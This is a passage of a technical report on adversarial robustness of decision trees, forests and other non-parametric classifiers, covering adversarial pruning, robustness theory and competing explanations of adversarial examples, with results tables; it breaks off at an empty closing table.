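Robust training often made trees less accurate. Conflicts in the data, such as nearly identical applicants with different outcomes, may explain some of that loss. But if the classes lie far apart, the loss must come from the learning method. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, studied this case for *non-parametric* methods, which classify an input mainly by the training examples around it. Trees and forests belong to this group because each leaf's prediction comes from the training examples in its box. The nearest-neighbour method, in which the k closest training examples vote, also belongs to it.

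### The most robust classifier possible

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its more probable label, which makes it as accurate as any classifier can be on unperturbed inputs, but its robust accuracy can be zero. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) describes data in which the more probable label alternates in stripes much narrower than the attacker's budget r. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the stripes, so an attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust accuracy of 50% on this data.

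*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines the *r-optimal* classifier as the one with the highest robust accuracy at budget r. This classifier has a region for each class. The regions are at least 2r apart and contain as many inputs of their own class as possible. Every point within r of a region gets that region's label, so an attacker with budget r can't change the label of an input that starts inside a region. When r = 0, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier.

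### Pruning the training data

Finding the r-optimal classifier requires knowing the true distribution of the data. *Adversarial pruning* approximates that classifier using only the training set. It deletes the fewest examples needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. With two classes, a matching method quickly finds which examples to delete. Vos and Verwer later used the same method for their limit on robust accuracy. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

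Suppose a lender records only debt, and the attacker's budget is 0.05. Applicants with different outcomes must then be at least 0.10 apart:

| Debt | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Repaid | Repaid | Defaulted | Repaid | Repaid | Defaulted | Defaulted | Defaulted |

A tree that splits midway between neighbouring applicants with different outcomes has three thresholds, at 0.25, 0.31 and 0.485. It classifies all eight applicants correctly, but five are within 0.05 of a threshold, so its robust accuracy is 3/8.

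Three pairs are too close: 0.22 and 0.28, 0.28 and 0.34, and 0.45 and 0.52. Deleting the defaulter at 0.28 resolves the first two, and deleting the repayer at 0.45 resolves the third. The new tree needs only one threshold, at 0.43. It misclassifies both deleted applicants, so ordinary accuracy falls to 6/8. The other six are at least 0.09 from the threshold, so robust accuracy rises to 6/8. By Vos and Verwer's limit, that is the highest robust accuracy any classifier could reach on these applicants.

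With two classes, the share of training examples that remain after pruning always equals this limit. Pruning only creates the gap, so a learning method that puts the threshold at its very edge, as XGBoost can, would still produce a fragile tree.

### What pruning did to trees and forests

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues developed a *region-based attack*. It divides the input space into convex regions in which the classifier predicts a single class, finds the nearest point in each region with a different prediction, and picks the closest of these. For a single tree, this is the leaf-box search described earlier, which is exact. Forests have too many regions to check, so the attack searches only 100 that contain nearby training examples of the other class.

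The forest distances are therefore upper bounds, and some are loose. For an ordinary forest on Australian credit data, the region-based attack gave an average distance of 0.446, while the label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues gave 0.364.

The experiments used nine two-class datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and trees at most five levels deep. Yang and colleagues compressed each image to 25 features, so the image distances aren't comparable with those measured on pixels. The table gives values before and after pruning with r = 0.3. Distances are L-infinity averages over 100 correctly classified test examples.

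| Dataset | Examples kept | Tree distance | Tree accuracy | Forest distance | Forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 0.070 → 0.166 | 85.5% → 83.5% | 0.446 → 0.465 | 84.5% → 84.0% |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 0.255 → 0.303 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 0.383 → 0.481 | 97.0% → 96.5% |
| Forest cover | 71% | 0.051 → 0.230 | 71.5% → 68.0% | 0.214 → 0.456 | 75.0% → 68.0% |
| Diabetes | 67% | 0.085 → 0.189 | 71.5% → 67.0% | 0.184 → 0.409 | 75.5% → 66.0% |
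| T-shirt against shirt | 61% | 0.079 → 0.203 | 80.5% → 77.0% | 0.188 → 0.333 | 79.0% → 75.5% |
| Dress against sandal | 87% | 0.115 → 0.237 | 99.5% → 94.0% | 0.246 → 0.346 | 100% → 92.5% |
| Fourclass (two features) | 68% | 0.137 → 0.416 | 90.0% → 68.0% | 0.133 → 0.478 | 98.0% → 66.5% |
| Half moons (two features) | 57% | 0.085 → 0.219 | 95.0% → 67.0% | 0.149 → 0.271 | 93.0% → 75.5% |
| 1 against 7 | 86% | 0.123 → 0.162 | 97.5% → 95.5% | 0.250 → 0.314 | 97.0% → 94.5% |

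Pruning raised every distance, by a factor of up to 4.5 for single trees and 3.6 for forests. It raised the distance more than Chen's robust splitting did on six of the nine datasets for trees and on seven for forests. Retraining forests on adversarial examples hardly helped.

Some of these gains mean little. The pruned forest for diabetes classified 66.0% of the test patients correctly, no better than a nearest-neighbour model that gave every patient the same answer, so it had probably learned little beyond the more common answer. Such a model is hard to fool but useless, and the average distance doesn't reveal this because it leaves out misclassified patients.

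The budget was also very large. With r = 0.3, examples of different classes must differ by at least 0.6 in some feature that runs from 0 to 1. On half moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, no classifier could have exceeded 57% robust accuracy on the training examples. With r = 0.1, the limit is 85%. Pruning with this smaller budget still nearly doubled the single tree's distance, from 0.085 to 0.167, and lowered its accuracy only to 89.5%.

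Pruning with r = 0.1 kept at least 94% of the training examples on seven of the nine datasets. Yet on four of those seven, an ordinary tree's average distance was below 0.1. Conflicts between training examples therefore can't explain much of the single trees' fragility at that budget.

### Nearest neighbours, kernels and histograms

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri asked which methods approach the r-optimal classifier as the training set grows. They began with *r-separated* data, in which the two classes are more than 2r apart, so a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. They call a method *r-consistent* if its robust accuracy at any budget slightly below r approaches the highest possible robust accuracy at r as the training set grows.

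Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem covers methods in which training examples cast weighted votes, with weights that depend on the examples' positions but not their labels. For ordinary accuracy on separated data, it is enough that distant examples lose their influence at typical inputs. For robustness, the theorem requires them to lose their influence at every point an attacker can reach from a typical input. This is sufficient because a repayer moved by less than r is still more than r away from every defaulter, and if examples that far away have almost no weight, the defaulters can't win the vote.

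On r-separated data, they found:

- **Nearest neighbours** are r-consistent if k becomes a vanishing share of the training set. Even k = 1 works.
- **Kernel classifiers**, which weight examples by a function of distance, are r-consistent if the function falls fast enough and its width shrinks to zero as the data grow. The bell-shaped Gaussian function qualifies.
- **Histograms** can fail, even though their ordinary accuracy approaches the best possible.

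The condition on kernels excludes functions that stop decreasing beyond some distance. Suppose 10% of the examples are at −1 and belong to one class, while 90% are at +1 and belong to the other. If the kernel is flat beyond a short distance, all examples have equal weight at −0.7, so the classifier predicts the class at +1 because it has more examples. An attacker can then fool the classifier by moving an input from −1 to −0.7.

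A histogram starts with one box around all the data. It splits any box that has too many training examples, halving it along every feature, and repeats this until no box has too many. Each box takes the majority label of its examples, and empty boxes take a default label.

In lending terms, the counterexample has equal numbers of repayers, with debts spread evenly from 0 to 0.25, and defaulters, with debts from 0.50 to 1. A threshold at 0.375 would withstand any change below 0.125. The histogram instead cuts at 0.50 and then at 0.25, leaving an empty box between the two groups. If it labels empty boxes "defaulted", an attacker who can change debt by up to 0.10 can push any repayer with debt above 0.15 into that box. This affects two-fifths of the repayers, or a fifth of all applicants, so robust accuracy is 80%. More data can't help, because the histogram never cuts an empty box. Ordinary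 accuracy doesn't suffer, since no real applicant falls in that box.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested both methods on half moons without noise, at a budget of 0.1. As the training set grew, the nearest-neighbour method's robust accuracy approached 100%, while the histogram's fell toward 50%. The histogram plausibly got worse because its boxes shrank, which left points on one crescent within reach of an empty box with the wrong default label.

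For data that aren't separated, they proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a suitable kernel is r-consistent. In a noisy version of half moons, nearest neighbours reached about 80% after pruning and the histogram reached 70%.

Using a single budget for all inputs is a limitation, since classes may be close together in one part of the space and far apart in another. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) proposes a different ideal, a classifier that matches the Bayes-optimal classifier wherever data occur and elsewhere uses the label of the nearest point where data occur. This keeps the highest possible ordinary accuracy and gives more protection where the classes are further apart. Nearest neighbours approach this ideal if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but remains a vanishing share of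 them. Some histograms again do not. In the lending example, this ideal would split the empty box at 0.375.

### Why the histogram result doesn't settle the case for trees

A classifier that cuts space into boxes can still perform well under attack. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies one that divides space into a regular grid of boxes and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. With the right box sizes, its worst-case error under attack shrinks as fast as any method's can, up to a constant factor. The boxes must stop shrinking at a size that depends on the attacker's budget. If label probabilities change at most in proportion to distance, that size is roughly the square root of the budget, or 0.1 for a budget of 0.01. The analysis assumes that data occur everywhere in the space, so with enough data no box stays empty. It also shows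 that when classes meet without a gap, attacks can cause some unavoidable extra error even if the true distribution is known.

Ordinary trees, unlike histograms, use labels to choose their thresholds, so neither the theorem nor the histogram counterexample applies to them directly. Every leaf also contains training examples, so it needs no default label. On the lending data, a tree that splits at midpoints would put its threshold near 0.375 and have 100% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.10.

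Using labels doesn't guarantee a robust tree, however. Suppose there are two features:

| Group | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 0 to 0.499 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Most defaulters | 0.501 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| One other defaulter | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Every repayer differs from every defaulter by at least 0.40 in one of the features. Splitting on debt at 0.50 separates the classes perfectly, while splitting on missed payments at 0.40 misclassifies one defaulter. Ordinary training therefore produces a single split on debt, even though changing debt by just over 0.001 can flip the predictions for the applicants closest to the threshold. If debts are spread evenly within each group, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.10 is about 80%.

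A robust tree exists for the same data. It first tests missed payments at 0.40 and then, for applicants below that value, tests debt at 0.725. It classifies every applicant correctly, and an attacker needs a change of about 0.20 or more to fool it. Ordinary training wouldn't find this tree with more data or with pruning at r = 0.2, which would delete nothing because no examples are close enough. Training would have to take the size of the gap into account, as robust splitting does.

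### A robust classifier may exist without being found

Image datasets show the same gap between the robustness that is possible and the robustness that training achieves. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between training images with different labels. The smallest distance on MNIST was 0.737. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is accurate on every point, even after changes of up to r. On the MNIST training images, such a classifier would withstand any change below about 0.37, whereas the changes needed to fool the ordinary boosted trees for 2s and 6s averaged 0.064.

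The proof assumes that we know everywhere each class can occur, which we can't determine from a finite sample. Two images of the same digit can also be far apart, because a single very different pixel is enough to make the L-infinity distance large. Separation therefore doesn't guarantee that a nearest-neighbour rule will classify new images well.

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves a similar result for trees. If d features run from −1 to 1 and the classes are at least 2r apart, a tree at most 6d/r levels deep can classify every training example correctly and robustly. But the tree may have to be enormous. If the label depends on whether an odd number of 30 yes-or-no features are "yes", the classes are as far apart as possible, yet any tree that is right 60% of the time needs more than 100 million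 nodes.

In the ionosphere radar data, which has 34 features scaled from 0 to 1, examples from different classes are at least 0.80 apart. A classifier could therefore have an adversarial distance of about 0.40 or more on all 351 examples. The average distance was 0.15 for ordinary trees and 0.25 for trees trained with robust splitting. The ordinary trees had about 11 nodes that tested a feature, while the general result allows a depth of up to 255 levels. With so few examples and so many features, a wide gap in the sample is weak evidence of a gap in the underlying distribution.

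Under the stronger assumption that a weighted sum of the features separates the classes by a margin γ, Moshkovitz and colleagues can train an accurate model that is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes of up to γ/2. The model counts votes from single-threshold tests, much like an ensemble of stumps, and is trained on examples shifted towards the opposite class. On the ionosphere data, it had an average distance of 0.28 and an accuracy of 86%, compared with 89% for ordinary trees. The guarantee explains almost none of that distance, because the measured margin was only 0.0007 even after 5% of the examples were removed.

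## What vulnerable trees show about the linear and gradient explanations

A tree can be fragile even when the classes are far apart, so the cause must lie at least partly in the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed adversarial examples to the classifier, but they argued that it was too linear. Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that this explanation doesn't fit boosted trees, which are extremely non-linear but were even easier to evade than neural networks.

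### What the counterexample refutes

Goodfellow's paper makes several claims, and vulnerable trees bear on them differently. The best known is that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. A vulnerable tree can't refute this, and only a linear model with many inputs and no adversarial examples could.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Their images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on these images ignores the left half and gives all the pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which produces an image that really lies between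 the two classes. Linear behaviour alone is therefore not enough to make a model vulnerable, although the example is artificial.

A decision tree trained on the same images would be much easier to fool. Any single pixel on the right separates the classes perfectly, so training would stop after one split, at a threshold of 0.5 on one pixel. Changing that pixel by 0.5 flips the prediction, at an L2 distance of 0.5. Fooling the linear model requires changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, at an L2 distance of about 35. The two distances are equal in L-infinity, but in the other norms the tree, a non-linear model, is far more fragile because it relies on only one pixel.

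Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. Trees are at most indirect evidence against this, since they aren't networks. But in the paper's summary, they attribute adversarial examples to models being "too linear, rather than too nonlinear". This is false of models in general. Trees have adversarial examples without being locally linear, so non-linearity alone doesn't protect a model.

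The same paper describes a kind of function that should resist attack, one whose outputs "become constant near training points" but still differ from one training point to another. Shallow linear models cannot represent such functions, whereas deep networks at least can. An ordinary tree ensemble is one of these functions because its output is constant around almost every training point, but the constant region may be only a few grey levels wide.

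One result in Kantchelian's comparison does fit the linear account. The RBF support vector machine seemed the hardest model to evade. Goodfellow and colleagues had got a similar result with an RBF network, which misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in these mistakes, compared with 97.6% for a maxout network. They attribute this to the fact that an RBF unit responds only near one stored point, while a linear unit responds to everything far enough in one direction.

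Both RBF results come from gradient-based attacks, which may have missed closer adversarial examples, and a model with an error rate of 55.4% is not immune. Even if we accept the results, the RBF machine and the trees are both very non-linear, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking. The type of non-linearity therefore seems to matter more than the degree.

### Many steps can act like a slope

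The best reply on behalf of the linear explanation is that a staircase looks like a ramp from far enough away. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave an example for a different purpose. He rounded each input value up to the next of c levels per unit,

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

before passing it to a fragile network. With c = 255, each step is one grey level. The derivative of the combined model is now zero almost everywhere, yet the network behaves as before, apart from the slight loss of precision. Plotted from 0 to 1, h looks like a straight line.

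Tree ensembles can have much wider steps than this and still behave like a linear model. Suppose the margin falls by ws whenever a feature crosses a threshold, and the thresholds are a distance s apart, so the overall slope is w. If the input lies at a random point between two thresholds and the budget ε is smaller than s, the attacker can reach the next threshold with probability ε/s. The expected fall in the margin is

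(ε/s) × ws = εw,

the same as for a linear model with weight w. The width of the steps has dropped out of the formula.

For one feature, the margin either drops by a full step or doesn't change, but across many features the total drop stays close to its average. With 784 pixels, steps of width 0.5, an overall slope of 0.05 and a budget of 0.1, the attacker can expect to cross about 157 thresholds. Each crossing lowers the margin by 0.025, for an expected total of 3.92, the same as for the logistic regression at the start of this report's linear calculation. If the pixels' positions are independent, the total typically varies by only about 0.28. The ensemble of 100 stumps described earlier has just one threshold per feature, yet its lowest margin still falls almost linearly, by 4 for each unit of budget.

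So the additive part of Goodfellow's account can hold without local linearity, because many small effects in the same direction add up to a large one whether each comes from a slope or a step.

The calculation assumes that inputs fall at random between thresholds, but for digit images many thresholds are very close to the most common pixel values. Suppose that changing one pixel from black to white lowers the margin by 0.5. In a linear model, brightening the pixel by 0.06 lowers the margin by 0.03. In a tree with its threshold at 0.03, the same change lowers it by the full 0.5, about 17 times as much. If the threshold is at 0.5, the change has no effect. Coarse linearity can therefore help explain why tree ensembles are vulnerable, but it can't by itself explain why exact search found them *more* vulnerable than logistic regression, because that also depends on where the thresholds are.

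### Tests with fewer features, shallower trees and more trees

Taking features away from the attacker should raise the adversarial distance gradually if the damage comes from many small steps. If it comes from one large jump, the distance should hardly change until the attacker loses the feature that causes the jump.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes experiments of this kind on image classifiers, in which the attacker may only change an image within a subspace of its 150,528 dimensions (three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels). Trees would allow a cleaner version, because researchers could freeze random sets of pixels and compute the exact distance each time. In the 100-stump ensemble, freezing every second useful feature doubles the L-infinity distance, from 0.105 to 0.21. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding curve for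 a trained tree ensemble.

Enlarging the images is a more obvious but less useful test of dimension. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. To make either model misclassify 99% of the test digits, they had to change each pixel by about 0.16 on average. By the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the larger images should have needed changes about seven times smaller. The two results may be compatible, because Simon-Gabriel's group also found that the effect of dimension weakens and eventually disappears as regularisation increases, and Tanay and Griffin say that less regularisation would have made their models more accurate.

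Results on enlarged images would be even harder to interpret with trees. An attacker can change every copy of a pixel without increasing the L-infinity distance, so it doesn't matter which copy a tree uses. The distance to the nearest adversarial example should therefore stay about the same under either explanation.

Comparing trees of different depths gives some evidence for the linear explanation, in which small effects add up. Ensembles of stumps are purely additive, because no leaf depends on more than one feature. In Andriushchenko and Hein's exact measurements, ordinary stumps had a higher robust error than ordinary trees of depth 4 when separating 2s from 6s (99.9% against 89.6%) and on both pairs of traffic signs. Depth clearly did not make those stumps fragile. In other experiments, deeper trees were easier to fool, so there may be no general rule.

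Comparing single trees with forests gives evidence that a single large jump can make a model vulnerable. Small effects have little room to add up in a single tree, so if addition were the main problem, a single tree should be safer than a forest. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, single trees had shorter average distances to adversarial examples than forests on eight of nine datasets. The forest distances are upper bounds, so the true gap is smaller, but averaging probably does help by shrinking each jump. Single trees seem to fail mainly at large jumps, while large ensembles still fail because many small jumps add up.

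### Three meanings of "gradient"

The gradient explanation also contains claims of different strength, because people use "a large gradient" to mean different things.

If "gradient" means the derivative at the input itself, trees refute both the claim that vulnerability requires a large gradient and the idea that gradient size tracks vulnerability across models in general. The natural and robust ten-digit ensembles of Chen and colleagues both have a gradient of zero at almost every image, yet their average exact distances to the nearest adversarial example differ by a factor of 24. Trees do not disprove the one-to-one relationship that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between average gradient size and vulnerability in neural networks. Their theory uses a first-order approximation, and they warn that the neglected terms may dominate for changes of finite size. In a tree, the first-order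 term is zero at almost every input, so the neglected terms account for any change in the output.

"Gradient" can also mean the change in the score over a finite distance, divided by that distance. The lender's applicant has a margin of +5 and can reach −3 by moving 0.05 in each feature, so the score changes at an average rate of 160 per unit. Vulnerable trees are consistent with this version of the gradient explanation, but it nearly restates the problem, because any score that changes sign within a small distance must change quickly compared with its margin. A full explanation would also have to say why the score changes so fast near real inputs.

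The two senses are related by smoothing. If we average a one-feature score f over a window of width h centred on x, the derivative of the average is

[f(x + h/2) − f(x − h/2)] / h.

At a debt of 0.48, the lender's total is flat for 0.02 in either direction, so the slope over a window of 0.02 is zero. A window of 0.06 includes the drop from +5 to +1 at 0.50 and gives a slope of (1 − 5)/0.06, or about −67. So a tree does provide useful information about direction, but only over a suitable window, which someone has to choose.

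We can't use the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the score changes, to tell robust trees from fragile ones. It is infinite for both, because a tree's score is a step function and jumps between points that are arbitrarily close together. Robustness depends on how far these jumps are from the data.

The last sense concerns an attacker's tools. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, and trees are an extreme case. Goodfellow used his staircase model to criticise CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from gradients at random points near the input. On the staircase, those gradients would all be zero, so CLEVER would give a fragile model a very high robustness score.

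*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that because the method samples many points, it is likely to include some outside a small region of masked gradients, but accepts that a staircase layer is a separate concern. Sampling many points doesn't help on a tree, because the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that an explanation of differentiable models may also cover non-differentiable ones, because attackers broke defences based on masked gradients by following the gradients of a differentiable approximation. The smoothing attack of Castiglione and colleagues works the same way on trees, but only partly succeeds. On German credit data, it found fewer adversarial examples than a genetic algorithm did, so following the smoothed model's gradients apparently misses some of the trees' adversarial examples.

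### Neural networks aren't very linear either

The linear explanation has a similar problem with neural networks, the models it was designed for. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) studies networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as units that output either their input or zero. Along any straight line through the input space, such a network is a series of linear pieces, and the paper's algorithm finds every point where one piece ends and the next begins.

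Researchers drew a line from each image to a version altered by the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many of the network's linear pieces, whereas both ends would lie on the same piece if the network were strictly linear around the image. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, lines towards adversarial examples crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as lines in random directions, but for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less.

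A function with many pieces can still be nearly straight if the pieces have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

That is right for strict local linearity, but the 250% figure compares whole gradients, with one entry for every pixel. The attack depends only on the slope in its own direction, where errors in different entries can cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's ten class scores along such a direction for one digit, and the curves had long, nearly straight sections. The gradient was also accurate enough to point the attack in a harmful direction. For networks as for trees, a defender of the linear account has to give up the claim of linearity near the input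 and argue instead that small effects add up over a distance.

Robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear, since the robust ones were more linear. Robust trees similarly have fewer breaks in their output near the data, because training moves the thresholds away from common feature values. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that it is unclear whether having fewer breaks makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness.

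### Glitches

If extreme non-linearity made trees fragile, the score should swing up and down near ordinary inputs. Chandra and colleagues call such a swing a *glitch*. It involves three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the middle one scores higher or lower than both of the others. In their example, a university's model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in score divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

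A model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant has a glitch. As one measure of irregularity in the cells' outlines increases, the predicted risk drops sharply and then rises again within a tiny range. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense.

A single tree can produce a glitch, because it can test the same feature twice. For example, a tree that splits on the grade at 8.62 and again at 8.68 could produce the university's glitch. Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch needs two thresholds for the same feature in two different trees, which can't be true in general. But an ensemble has many more pairs of thresholds than a single tree, so it has many more opportunities for glitches.

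Their counts suggest that glitches cause few of the trees' adversarial examples. Around test inputs for ten published ensembles, they found 5,440 ordinary robustness violations and only 177 glitches. The naturally trained ensemble for handwritten digits had 2,352 violations and no glitches near the sampled images. When they searched the whole input space instead, they found that the same ensemble had glitches in at least 249 of the 357 pixels tested. Most of these glitches must lie far from real digits.

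This is evidence against the older view that adversarial examples lie in small pockets scattered around every input, at least when only one feature changes. A swing in the model's output that appears only when several pixels change together would not count as a glitch under this definition, and attacks on digits usually change several pixels.

Robust training removed the glitches near test inputs for web spam (72 in the natural model, none in the robust one) but not for the ijcnn1 competition data (31 and 34). Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, though they haven't tested this.

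### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation and proposed their own. Real data usually occupy a thin part of the input space. Most images of digits, for example, vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can separate the classes well within this thin region but tilt so far that it passes very close to the data. A small step in a direction in which the data hardly vary then crosses the boundary.

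They calculated how little such a tilt affects the accuracy of linear classifiers. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 10% to 90% of a right angle, changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the inputs. Test accuracy would hardly change, even though the boundary would be much closer to the data.

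A single tree node's boundary is always perpendicular to one axis, so it can't tilt in this way. But it can put the whole boundary across a feature that barely varies, which is more extreme. Suppose a feature is 0.010 in one class and 0.012 in the other. A linear model needs a weight of 1,000 to turn this difference into a score difference of 2, and regularisation strongly discourages such weights. A tree needs only one threshold at 0.011 and leaf scores of −1 and +1. The split rule depends only on the order of the values, so the width of the gap doesn't affect the choice of split. Regularising the leaf scores shrinks the jump in score at the threshold but doesn't move the threshold.

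Boundary tilting therefore predicts that trees will be especially fragile when features with little variation help to separate the classes. Rotating the data before training, so that directions of low variance become separate features, would test this. If the prediction is right, trees trained on the rotated data should be easier to fool than equally accurate trees trained on the original data.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works in neural networks by removing this tilt. For trees, the corresponding claim follows from the split rule. If a feature's range is smaller than the attacker's budget, the attacker can move every example to either side of any threshold, so robust splitting gives the feature a score of zero and never uses it.

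Tanay and Griffin also distinguish adversarial examples that come with a gain in accuracy from those that a better classifier could avoid without losing accuracy. They defined both for linear models, but robust trees show a similar contrast. On all ten digits, Chen and colleagues increased the distance without losing accuracy, so the original fragility was avoidable. On cod-rna, accuracy fell by 8.5 points, so at least some of the fragility seems to have come from using small but informative differences.

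### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker perturbs each input to make y·f(x) as low as possible. Useful features that fail this test are *non-robust*. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a model will use both robust and non-robust ones.

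This definition doesn't require a gradient, so it covers tree splits. Suppose 2s and 6s are equally common, and a certain pixel is fully inked in 80% of 2s and 20% of 6s and blank in the rest. Let f be +1 when the pixel's value is above a threshold and −1 when it is below, and let y be +1 for a 2 and −1 for a 6.

| Threshold | Average y·f, no attack | Average y·f, budget 0.1 | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
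| 0.01 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Useful but non-robust |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Robustly useful |

With the threshold at 0.01, an attacker can't move a 2 across the split by erasing its ink but can move any 6 across it by adding a faint smudge. With the threshold at 0.50, neither attack works. The two splits agree on every unaltered image, so they fit the data equally well. On digits, then, the non-robust feature comes partly from where the algorithm put the threshold, not from the data alone. The theory fits trees much better where the informative differences are small, as they seem to be in cod-rna.

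In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered small colour photographs so that a network assigned each one to a chosen class, then labelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful on real images.

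The same experiment is possible with trees, but a success would be hard to interpret. A new tree trained on 6s that are labelled "2" and have smudges where 2s have ink would probably learn something true about 2s. That would show that the pixels carry useful information, but not that a tree has to use it in a fragile way.

Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and later work has found some. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained model. They retrain the same network four times from different random starts and measure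 how much the adversarial alteration changes the four networks' average output. A change as large as the usual difference between the two classes suggests a pattern in the data, and almost no change suggests a bug.

At small budgets, a sizeable share of the examples for ordinary networks were bugs, but at larger budgets most used patterns in the data. Bugs were also easy to undo. When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured examples designed not to fool the other networks, 86% went back to their original label, compared with about 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

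Trees would suit this test well because exact search can find the nearest adversarial example for each input. Researchers could retrain an ensemble on several resamples of the data and check whether the same change still lowers the margin. Glitches would presumably turn out to be bugs, while a threshold that appears in every retrained ensemble would reflect a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues warn that their measure assumes repeated training gives similar decision boundaries. Single trees often change a lot from one resample to the next, so the test would be more reliable for large ensembles.

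### Whether a shared weakness means a shared cause

Adversarial examples made for one kind of model often fool another. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) takes this as a sign that different algorithms learn similar decision boundaries and that the weakness is universal. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the transfer by linearity, since different models may all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Ilyas and colleagues explain it by non-robust features that different models learn from the same data. If trees share adversarial examples with networks, either explanation could apply to both kinds of model.

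Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples made for one model also fool others. They used handwritten digits and five models: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model. The tree was the easiest to fool with examples made for other models. Depending on the source model, between 47% and 89% of the examples fooled it, including 87% of those made for logistic regression. The network was the hardest to fool, with success rates between 1% and 38%.

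These figures are weaker evidence of a shared cause than they look. The attack on logistic regression moved every pixel by 0.25. If many of the tree's thresholds were just above zero, random changes of that size would also have crossed many of them, even if the two models had nothing in common. Testing such random changes would show how much of the 87% comes from the direction of the attack. Transfer from the tree to the other models also isn't comparable with transfer to the tree, because examples made for the tree changed the image by only about 1% on average, while those made for the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine changed it by 11.5%.

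Papernot and colleagues also trained five models of each kind on separate parts of the data. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They transferred less often between trees, which suggests that many of a tree's adversarial examples fool only that tree.

Agreement on the wrong answer would be better evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network. When a softmax classifier was also fooled, it gave the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Running this test on a tree ensemble, with random changes for comparison, would show whether the ensemble makes the same mistakes as a network or simply makes mistakes easily.

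Without such a test, shared vulnerability shows only that both kinds of model have decision boundaries close to the data. A boundary can be close because a model has small weights spread over many pixels, or because a tree has one threshold in a narrow gap between feature values.

| Explanation | Prediction for trees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
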